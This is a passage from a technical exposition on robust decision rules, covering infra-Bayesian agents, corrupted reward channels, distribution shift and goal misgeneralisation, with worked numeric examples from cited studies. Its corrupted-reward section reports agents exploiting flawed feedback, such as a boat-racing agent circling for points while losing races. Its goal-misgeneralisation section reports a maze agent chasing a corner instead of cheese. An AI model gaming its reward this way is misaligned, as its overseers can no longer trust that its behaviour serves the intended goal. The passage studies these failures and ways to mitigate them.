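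In Blesch and Eisenhauer's test, the true distribution of monthly use was the same at every mileage, so the rectangular set guarded against combinations that could not occur. They simulated many possible true distributions, gave the manager 55 months of data each time, and looked for the best confidence level. A level of 36% gave the best worst-case performance, 10% gave the lowest maximum regret, and zero gave the best average over all the distributions. Even a manager who cared only about the worst case would therefore have done better with a much smaller ball than the usual 95% one. The exact figures depend on the costs, which they raised above Rust's estimates so that mileage would matter more.

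### Keeping to the plan

The designer could instead leave her set as it is and commit to the economy setting, which brings her loss back to 0.5. This fits Wald's approach of choosing a whole rule in advance, and it is easy to arrange for a machine, which she can program once. But she has to work out the whole plan at once, and she must be willing to follow it even on a night when the lamp shows "open" and the vent could be open with probability 0.9.

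*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, has an update rule that gives an agent a reason to follow it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe the rule in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent's belief is a set of probability distributions, each with a number attached. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds the value it expected from them to that number instead of discarding it.

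Suppose the lamp shows "open". For a given π, using the economy setting contributes 0.5π to the overall expected loss. The case in which the lamp shows "shut" didn't happen, but its contribution of 0.5(1 − π) still counts, making the total 0.5 for every π. If she switches to full heating, the total is 0.3 + 0.5(1 − π), which could be as high as 0.75, so she keeps to her plan.

If she faces the same lamp every night, ignoring losses in a situation that did not arise adds 0.1 to her average nightly loss, with no offsetting benefit. This counts against the objection that such losses shouldn't affect what she does now.

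### Learning which model is true

A worst-case rule can learn if the designer separates what is fixed but unknown from what may change at any moment. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a robot that tidies a room with people in it. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but the robot can only have a set of distributions for the people's behaviour, and the people may react to its earlier actions.

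In their framework, a model assigns to each action a convex set of distributions over what the agent will observe. The agent has a list of models and doesn't know which is true. In each round, nature may choose any distribution in the true model's set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent competes with the best reward that the true model guarantees:

regret = T × (highest guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward over T rounds).

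Suppose one model guarantees that setting A of a controller earns at least 0.5 per day, and another guarantees that setting B earns at least 0.7. Neither model constrains the other setting's rewards. If the second model is true, an agent with low regret must average nearly 0.7 or more per day in the long run, even if B's rewards vary arbitrarily between 0.7 and 1. If both are true, regret is measured against the higher guarantee. Appel and Kosoy don't use the best action in hindsight as the benchmark because, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

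Their algorithm makes an estimate of how the world behaves in each round and then chooses an action, partly at random, that should either earn a good reward or help to tell the models apart. The main theorem states that, whichever model is true,

regret ≤ 2T·D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

The *decision-estimation coefficient*, D(ε), measures how hard the list of models is to learn. Roughly, it is the most reward the agent could be missing if the true model were one that the agent's actions can barely distinguish from its estimate. The number β limits the total error of the estimates, α limits how far they overstate the rewards, and δ is the chance that such a limit fails.

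A separate limit on overstatement is necessary because imprecise models are hard to contradict. If a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the actual reward is always 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is too high but consistent with the model. Appel and Kosoy therefore run the estimator like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the estimate departs from it. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits if the estimate overstates the rewards. The odds are set so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. Since no bettor can hold more than that total, none can keep winning, and the estimates can't stay badly wrong or too optimistic for long.

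For a list of N models, β is at most log(2N/δ), so doubling the list raises this bound by only about 0.7. The overstatement term α grows slightly faster than √T. With δ = 1/T, it adds at most 0.06 to the average regret per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.007 over a million. If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, the total regret grows slightly faster than √T, and the average regret goes to zero. If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep the total regret within T^c for any exponent c below 1.

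The theory also covers robust Markov decision processes with unknown uncertainty sets. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret over T episodes grows roughly as H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). However, the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could match the √T growth.

### Two experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

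Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set of them, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner.

In the first experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that each pay 1 or 0. Something unknown, possibly an adversary, resets the chances of winning before every pull. Arm 1's chance is always between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulls arm 2, because its chance of winning is at least 0.4, while arm 1's could be as low as 0.3. Even if arm 1 repeatedly pays more, the agent doesn't switch, since an adversary could keep arm 1's chance high and then lower it once the agent switched.

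At worst, this policy falls short of the better arm by 0.3 per pull, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 could fall short by 0.5. The Bayesian agents in the comparison put all their prior probability on one corner of the allowed range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of prior matters than of an advantage over Bayesian methods in general.

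An adversary doesn't by itself justify ignoring the evidence, either. Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits, like those for non-stochastic control, shift towards whatever has worked well, and in the long run they collect nearly as much reward as the better fixed arm. They therefore also average at least about 0.4, and more if arm 1 keeps yielding higher rewards. Over 10,000 pulls, their guarantee is only a few hundredths per pull weaker than arm 2's. Sticking to arm 2 is right if there will be few pulls or if every pull needs the guarantee.

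In the second experiment, one arm wins with a fixed probability of 0.7 and the other with a fixed probability of 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns prior probabilities to which arm pays better, but not to whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign prior probabilities to both. The table gives the results for the Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

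| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a disaster | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm to avoid. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, the agent took the worse arm on about 99 of 100 pulls in the safe worlds. It hardly ever pulled the better arm, so it never found out that arm was harmless.

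When 99% of worlds are risky, the agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When only 1% are risky, its caution causes high regret. The percentiles for the Bayesian leave out the rare disasters, but even if its regret were the full 960 in every risky world, that would add only 9.6 to its average.

On these figures, pulling the better-paying arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 on average in a risky one, so avoiding it is right for a single pull if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. Someone who can't say whether the chance is 1% or 20% has a good reason to keep avoiding the arm, unlike someone with records of many similar machines.

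### When the feedback itself is wrong

So far, the agent could trust its record of how well it had done. Suppose instead that the greenhouse controller learns from a camera that scores the plants' health, and at one setting glare makes every leaf look perfect. The controller will choose that setting even if the plants are dying. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this kind of problem. In one example it cites, an agent trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

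In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines what reward the agent observes there. If every true reward and every corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any rule is at least half that of the worst rule. This is because every world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, while the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. A rule therefore makes the same choices in both worlds, so if it earns G over t steps in the first, it earns t − G in the second. Let M and m be the most and the least that any rule could earn in the first world. The rule's regret is M − G there and G − m in the mirror world. These two regrets add up to M − m, which is the worst rule's regret in the first world, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

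The agent therefore needs some assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues first assume that only a few states are corrupt, that many states have high true rewards and that the agent can stay in any state. Bayesian agents can still fail almost completely, even if they treat the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. With ten states, two of which may be corrupt, the regret can be 0.9 per step. After trying every state, the agent settles on the one it thinks is best, and that state is corrupt in some world that fits all its observations.

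Letting the agent observe a state's reward from other states can solve the problem of corrupt rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no evidence against an inflated reward in a corrupt state. Suppose observations made in at most q states are unreliable. If the agent can check each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, it can learn all the true rewards, and its average regret goes to zero. With more than 2q states, correct observations always outnumber false ones. For example, if one camera position is unreliable, three positions that can each see every plant are enough.

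Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations made back in the lab, or stories that describe many situations, could meet this condition. Watching a supervisor act may not, because the supervisor's actions mostly give information about nearby states. The result covers errors that depend on where the agent is when it observes, but the vote would fail if a gardener misjudged the same plant from every position.

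If no such data are available, the agent can choose partly at random. A *quantilising* agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least c, and stays there. If a fraction f of the states is corrupt and high rewards are common enough, at least a fraction 1 − c of the states clears the threshold, so the agent's expected true reward is at least

c(1 − f/(1 − c)).

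The best threshold is c = 1 − √f, which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √f)² per step. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt (f = 0.001), the limit is about 0.06. Randomising helps because an agent that looks for the highest reward goes straight to the states with inflated rewards. It would not help if corruption affected states at random.

Everitt and colleagues tried this on a small grid with one corrupt tile and one, two or four good ones. With four good tiles, a standard learning algorithm observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.01. Quantilising agents earned a true average of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one good tile, the quantilising agents earned 0.05 to 0.38. Most tiles had low rewards, so the guarantee didn't apply. The results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

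Abram Demski, in *Learning Normativity*, doubts that any source of feedback can be fully trusted. Teachers make mistakes, demonstrations contain errors and even dictionaries have misprints, yet children learn to speak correctly from them. A learner can allow for such errors by treating each report as evidence of limited strength. If a gardener is nine times as likely to say "healthy" of a healthy plant as of a sick one, hearing it raises the probability that the plant is healthy from 50% to 90%. Two equally strong reports that the plant is sick then lower it to 10%.

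Demski argues that this is still not enough, because the learner should also be able to revise its interpretation of the reports. It might discover that the gardener is careless just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "bad" and sometimes only "unusual". But somebody has to specify how it learns these meanings, and that specification could be wrong too. Learning the specification from further feedback raises the same problem one level up. Demski's first attempt at a solution, which he offers only as a proof of concept, uses quantilisation at all levels at once.

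Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result supports part of this argument, since it shows that every learner needs an assumption that links feedback to the truth. With their majority vote, no single source has to be trustworthy, as long as the limit q on the number of bad sources is right. The greenhouse designer still has to judge that limit herself. She should keep the original photographs, the gardener's notes and the scores so that she can reinterpret them if she turns out to be wrong.

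## Errors outside the assumed set and distribution shift

Suppose the designer planned for one unreliable camera position out of three, but two are unreliable. If those two agree on a wrong score, they outvote the good camera, and the controller learns from false scores with no sign that anything is wrong. Every guarantee in the earlier sections has a similar limit: it may not hold when errors fall outside the set it assumes.

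*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution a designer prepared for and the one that occurs when her rule is used. A shift may leave a guarantee intact or make it worthless, depending on what the guarantee limits and what it assumes.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | loss averaged over the prior | the prior matches how often each error distribution occurs |
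| Worst case | expected loss | the true distribution is in the ambiguity set |
| Penalty | expected loss, more loosely the further the truth is from the reference model | the truth departs from the model only where the opponent could distort it |
| Regret | shortfall from the best rule for the true distribution | the true distribution is in the ambiguity set |
| Set sized from data | expected loss, with a chosen probability | past and future errors come from the same distribution |
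| Small gain | energy of the deviation relative to the disturbance | the model error's gain is below a stated bound |

Bennouna and Van Parys define the guarantee for rules fitted to data more precisely. With high probability, the loss the designer calculates from her log must be at least the true expected loss for every rule simultaneously. The guarantee has to cover every rule because of the optimizer's curse. They add that a designer could satisfy this definition by assigning every rule an infinite loss, so a useful guarantee must also be reasonably tight.

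### Shifts that stay inside the limit

The worst-case and small-gain conditions don't depend on why the errors changed or how suddenly. If someone swaps a good sensor for a poor one overnight, the error distribution shifts a lot, but the variance is still at most 4. With k = 0.2, the expected loss of each correction therefore stays at or below 0.80, and the designer doesn't need to know about the swap.

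The small-gain theorem likewise covers any model error within its bound, even a nonlinear or changing one, but the system can still deviate far from its target. In the compost greenhouse with K = 0.7, an error of 0.4 in the growth coefficient raises the loop gain from 2 to 10. A steady push of one degree per step could then hold the greenhouse 10 degrees off target, which might kill the plants even though the loop is stable.

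### Leaving the set in the correction example

The table shows what the rules from earlier sections lose under two faults that most of them don't allow for. Leaving the controller off would lose 1.00 in both cases.

| Rule | k | Loss, v = 9 | Loss, v = 4 and correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 0.4 | 1.80 | 1.48 |
| Bayesian, equal weights | 0.364 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Penalty, θ = 4/9 | 0.333 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
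| Worst case | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Info-gap, limit 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

In the first case, the errors are larger than the assumed set allows. Each extra unit of variance adds k² to the loss, which is 0.16 for the regret rule and 0.04 for the worst-case rule, so a more cautious rule fails more gradually. The worst-case rule goes above its guaranteed maximum loss of 0.80 as soon as v exceeds 4, but it does no worse than switching off until v passes 9. The info-gap rule's guarantee still holds at v = 9, the largest variance it tolerates.

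In the second case, the error has an unmodelled structure. Its variance is 4, which is within the limit, but it has a correlation of −0.5 with the deviation. A sensor in a thick casing could behave like this, since it would tend to read too low when the air is too warm and too high when the air is too cold. The cross term in the loss no longer drops out, and

loss = (1 − k)² + k²v − 2k(1 − k)c,

where c is the covariance of the error and the deviation. Here c = −0.5 × 1 × 2 = −1, and with v = 4 the formula reduces to 1 + 3k². Every correction does harm, however small. The reading's covariance with the deviation is 1 − 1 = 0, so it gives a proportional controller nothing to work with.

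Choosing a larger variance limit while keeping the independence assumption would not have prevented this, unless the limit was so large that k was practically zero. The energy guarantee from the control-engineering view covers this fault, but it allows a loss of up to 1.6 for k = 0.2.

Other errors depend on the rule, for example when the sensor hangs above the heater. Suppose the sensor in the compost greenhouse reads c degrees too high for each degree of heating in the previous step, and c degrees too low for each degree of cooling. The designer can't include this fault in a set of fixed error distributions, because K determines the heating and therefore the error.

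She can still apply the small-gain theorem if she calculates the gain from sensor errors to heating. That gain is K times the loop's largest sensitivity, which for all three controllers occurs when the error changes sign at every reading. For K = 1.2, the largest sensitivity is 2.2, so the gain is 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64 and the loop is stable for c below 1/2.64 = 0.38.

| K | Tolerated error in the growth coefficient | Tolerated warming of the sensor, c |
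|---|---|---|
| 0.367 | 0.17 | 2.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The controller that performs best with a wrong growth coefficient is the worst with a warm sensor, because it reacts strongly to every reading. A designer who calls one of these controllers robust therefore has to specify the type of error.

### Robust training that changes nothing

Machine learning offers many tests of these conditions, because trained models are often used on data unlike their training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. The robust version minimises the highest loss that can result from reweighting those examples within a φ-divergence ball around the data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for classification the robust version can end up no better than ordinary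 training.

Suppose a classifier loses 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise. The opponent gains only by moving weight from the examples the classifier gets right to those it gets wrong, and how far he can go depends only on the share of mistakes. With a chi-squared ball of radius 0.25, he can raise an error rate p to

p + √(0.25p(1 − p)).

This raises an error rate of 10% to 25%, and one of 20% to 40%. The classifier with the lower error rate on the training distribution also has the lower worst-case error rate, so both criteria rank classifiers in the same order. The only exception is when the opponent can raise the error rates to 100%, because the robust criterion then can't distinguish the classifiers.

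In practice, training minimizes a smooth loss instead of the number of mistakes. Hu and colleagues show that, for a classifier that outputs a single number, every stationary point of the robust problem (where small changes no longer help) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, but the goal is still the best classifier on the *training* distribution. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, at least one robust solution makes the same predictions as that classifier.

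These results don't apply to every robust method. In regression, where the designer cares about squared error in both training and use, the steeper loss can give protection. The trouble in classification arises partly because classifiers are judged by how many mistakes they make, and partly because the set is so broad that the opponent can single out any example. Hu and colleagues recommend building assumptions about the structure of the shift into the set.

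### Groups the designer can name

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) let the opponent reweight only whole groups. In their main example, a network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds in photographs with artificial backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, so the network can do well on average by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land.

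The ambiguity set contains every mixture of four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Expected loss is linear in the mixture's proportions, so the worst mixture always consists of a single group, and training minimises the largest group loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new test data for this task and two others.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | Group-robust, stopped early |
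|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences agree or conflict | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

At standard settings, the robust objective barely helped on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example in every group, so there was no group loss left to reduce. Their failures on the small groups appeared only on new data. Stopping training early kept the networks from memorising the examples, and the choice of objective then mattered a great deal. A much stronger penalty on large weights also worked for the two image tasks. Average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than with ordinary training (first column), which seems a small drop.

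A correct ambiguity set is therefore not enough. The guarantee applies to the largest *true* group loss, but the algorithm uses only the loss on the training examples, and with 56 photographs the two can differ greatly. In one of the bird networks, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest.

The designer also has to know the groups. All these tests changed the proportions of groups already in the training data, and none included a new group, such as a new hospital or country.

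### Tests on natural shifts

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets with distribution shifts from real applications. It distinguishes *subpopulation shift*, in which the proportions of known groups change, from *domain generalisation*, in which the test data come from groups absent from the training data. Some of the data sets combine the two.

The one data set with only a subpopulation shift contains online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones whichever demographic group they mention. Group-robust training raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, a clear gain but still below the 92.2% that ordinary training averaged over all comments.

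On each of the other nine tasks, group-robust training had a lower average score than ordinary training, though some of the differences were within the variation between runs. One task is to find tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals. Ordinary training gave 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from an unseen hospital, where group-robust training gave 68.4%. This is unsurprising, because the guarantee for group-robust training covers only mixtures of the training hospitals, and a new hospital lies outside that set.

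WILDS doesn't show how often real shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues kept only data sets where performance dropped substantially. They report several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places. They also warn against attributing every drop to the shift. A model that counts wheat heads in Europe may do worse in North America partly because the wheat there is harder to count, in which case a model trained on North American photographs would also do poorly. They therefore compared models on the same test data where they could.

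Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran a larger comparison on images alone. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven data sets, each time holding out one domain, such as sketches, for testing. With careful tuning, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and group-robust training 65.5%.

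They also found that how one picks a method's settings can matter more than the method. They tested *invariant risk minimisation*, a method for finding features that predict the label in the same way in every domain, on a set of coloured digits. Colour helps to predict the label in this set, but the relationship changes between domains. The method scored 70.2% when the experimenters picked its settings using data from the test domain, but 51.8% when they used data from the training domains, which failed to identify the better settings.

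Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every such method relies on an assumption about what stays the same between domains, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. These studies are several years old and used networks that are small by today's standards, so their exact scores are out of date. But the mismatch they expose between a new domain and a mixture of old ones does not depend on network size.

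### Making the decision less fragile

A recent approach builds robustness into the decision that follows a prediction. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026) study decisions such as routing trucks in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, where a model predicts the costs and a linear program picks the cheapest plan. The plan can change abruptly when a prediction changes slightly. If one road is predicted to cost 10.0 and another 10.1, all the traffic takes the first road, but a small error in either figure could send it all to the second.

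Tan and colleagues let the true costs lie anywhere within a fixed distance of the prediction and choose the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of the squared flows, for a suitable γ. With two roads and predicted costs y₁ and y₂, the share of traffic on the first road becomes

½ + (y₂ − y₁)/(2γ),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the first road gets 55% of the traffic, and if the predictions were the other way round it would get 45%. An error in the prediction now moves the plan a little instead of reversing it.

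They also train the prediction model on the cost of the robust plans it leads to, because a model trained for the ordinary plan may be badly suited to the robust one. In transport and portfolio experiments, their method had the lowest cost or came close to it. Its advantage was clearest when there were few samples, when many decisions had to be made at once, or when the model was misspecified. It often achieved these low costs even though its predictions were less accurate than those of competing methods.

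These results support robust training more than the older image tests do, but they come from an easier setting. The designer knows exactly how a wrong cost affects the decision, whereas nobody can predict how a new hospital's slides will differ. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that omitted variables leave a bias that no training criterion removes. The robust plan only limits the damage from that bias.

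### Errors in the labels

The same distinctions matter when the errors are in the labels. In *preference training*, for example, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Some of the comparisons are wrong, and usually nobody knows how many.

Suppose 55 of 100 raters choose answer A over answer B, and up to 20% of the labels may be wrong. If the errors are random flips at a rate ε, the true share who prefer A is

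(0.55 − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which is 0.58 for ε = 0.2. The preference is a little stronger than it looks, and A is still the better answer. The result is the same for any lower rate of flips, so the designer doesn't need to know ε.

Now suppose that 20 raters didn't read the answers and chose A because it was longer. Among the other 80, only 35 chose A, so B is the better answer. The share of bad labels hasn't changed, but training that is robust to random flips would not protect against these errors and could strengthen the apparent preference for A. Bennouna and Van Parys's allowance for wholly corrupted data would cover this case, but with 55 votes against 45 it would also leave the designer unable to tell which answer is better.

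### Randomised simulators

Engineers often train robot controllers in a simulator, which is inaccurate in places. *Domain randomisation* varies simulator settings such as friction or motor strength during training, in the hope that the real robot's values lie within the ranges covered.

Venkataraman and Seiler explain why some protection of this kind is necessary. A manufacturer may train a controller on one robot and install it on many others of the same type. If the stability margins are small enough, ordinary manufacturing tolerances can make some of those robots unstable.

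Good performance in training doesn't show whether the margins are small. Venkataraman and Seiler trained controllers for their simplified flexible aircraft 25 times without randomisation. The best controllers performed 4% to 18% worse than the optimum, but the least robust of them was guaranteed to tolerate a change in gain of only about 1.3%, compared with about 31% for the most robust. Varying the strength of the control action during training raised the margins here too, but again reduced performance somewhat. These trials were all in simulation, so they show that randomisation protects against the error it imitates, but not whether real robots have that error.

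Domain randomisation minimises the average loss over a simulated range of settings, so it is a Bayesian rule whose prior is the designer's choice of range. A rare setting contributes little to the average, so a controller can fail badly in that setting and still have a nearly optimal average loss.

### Regret training and unintended goals

Rare cases matter particularly when an agent could learn the wrong goal from training. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that its designer didn't intend. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to that corner does as well in those mazes as one that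 has learned to find cheese.

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes, and the reward always lies between 0 and 1. A corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. No real training process finds the exact optimum. If training can stop at any average reward within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce the corner-seeking mouse.

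Minimax regret avoids this problem. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has a maximum regret of zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, however rare, and therefore under every distribution of mazes. This rules out the corner-seeking mouse, which has a large regret in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

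Minimising the worst-case *loss* wouldn't work, for the same reason that the minimax choice of k failed with the leaky vent. If some mazes offer little reward under any policy, they determine the worst-case loss, and the mouse can ignore the cheese in the other mazes without changing that loss.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small grid worlds. In practice, regret-based training means storing mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high and training on them. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that distinguish the true goal from the unintended one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on mazes of that kind.

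With domain randomisation, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share of mazes that separated the goals reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, every regret-based method tested was already reliable at 1%. The most advanced method edits existing mazes to make new ones. Given the exact value of the best possible reward in each maze, it worked in all three worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 separated the goals.

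Outside an experiment, nobody knows the best possible reward, so the algorithm has to estimate it, for instance from the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that maze. In the third environment, the agent collects keys to open chests. The mazes that mattered had few chests, and the agent rarely did well in them by chance. The algorithm therefore underestimated the best possible reward in those mazes, calculated little regret and neglected them. With this estimate, the maze-editing method did worse than domain randomisation.

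In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) confirm that the usual regret estimates fail to identify challenging environments, and that the problem worsens in larger environments. They propose another estimate and a generator that gets more frequent feedback on the environments it builds. Together these consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. Regret estimation is therefore improving, but current methods still only approach the ideal described by the theorem.

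The theorem also assumes that the deployment mazes belong to the set the designer specified, and that the reward is correct in rare mazes. If no training maze distinguished the goals, regret-based training could help only if its edits created one that did. An error in the reward for unusual mazes would be worse, because the algorithm would select for those mazes.

Researchers can also study empirically which goals a training process produces. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 environments unlike those in training, and frames the problem as predicting an agent's behaviour from its pipeline. Such predictions could help a designer decide where to look for failures when she can't list every environment in advance. However, training an agent in a new way is itself a distribution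 shift, so predictions based on past pipelines may not hold.

### Checking whether a shift lies in the set

A designer can look for errors outside her set before deployment by testing the rule in environments that were not used to design it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this assumes the test environments and the future ones come from a common source. Even if they do, the number of environments limits what she can learn, however much data she collects in each. If the controller works in all 20 greenhouses chosen at random, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 14%, compared with 45% if it works in all of 5.

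After deployment, she can monitor the readings. If the sensor's error variance is at most 4 and its errors are independent of the drift, the readings have a variance of at most 5. Suppose an alarm sounds when the mean square of the last 100 readings exceeds 6.2. If the drift and errors are independent and normally distributed, a sensor with an error variance of 4 would trigger the alarm in about 5% of batches of 100 readings. A sensor with an error variance of 9 would fail to trigger it in only about 1 batch in 1,000.

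Such an alarm can justify a less cautious rule. If the sensor degrades to v = 9, the regret rule loses 0.80 more per correction than the worst-case rule, or about 80 over the 100 readings before the alarm sounds. With a good sensor, it loses 0.25 less per correction, so it recovers those 80 in 320 corrections, which is about a day if the controller acts every five minutes.

The same alarm would miss the sensor in the thick casing, because its readings have a variance of 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, which makes it look better than a poor sensor. A designer who tuned the controller to these readings would infer an error variance of 2, raise k to 0.33 and increase her loss from 1.12 to 1.33. To detect the problem, she again needs to compare the sensor with a better thermometer hung beside it. After 50 independent comparisons, a correlation of −0.5 between the error and the deviation would be about 3.5 standard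 errors from zero.

If the log was recorded with the heating off, she could not learn from it that the heater warms the sensor, however long the log was. To find that fault, she has to run the heater and watch both thermometers.

She also has to decide what the controller should do when an alarm sounds. In the correction example, it can switch off, which limits the loss to 1. In the compost greenhouse, switching off would let every deviation grow by 20% per step, so the fallback has to be another controller. K = 0.367 is the safest of the three if the heater is warming the sensor, but the first to fail if the compost is fermenting faster than the model predicts. One fallback can't cover both faults, so she needs a separate check for each.
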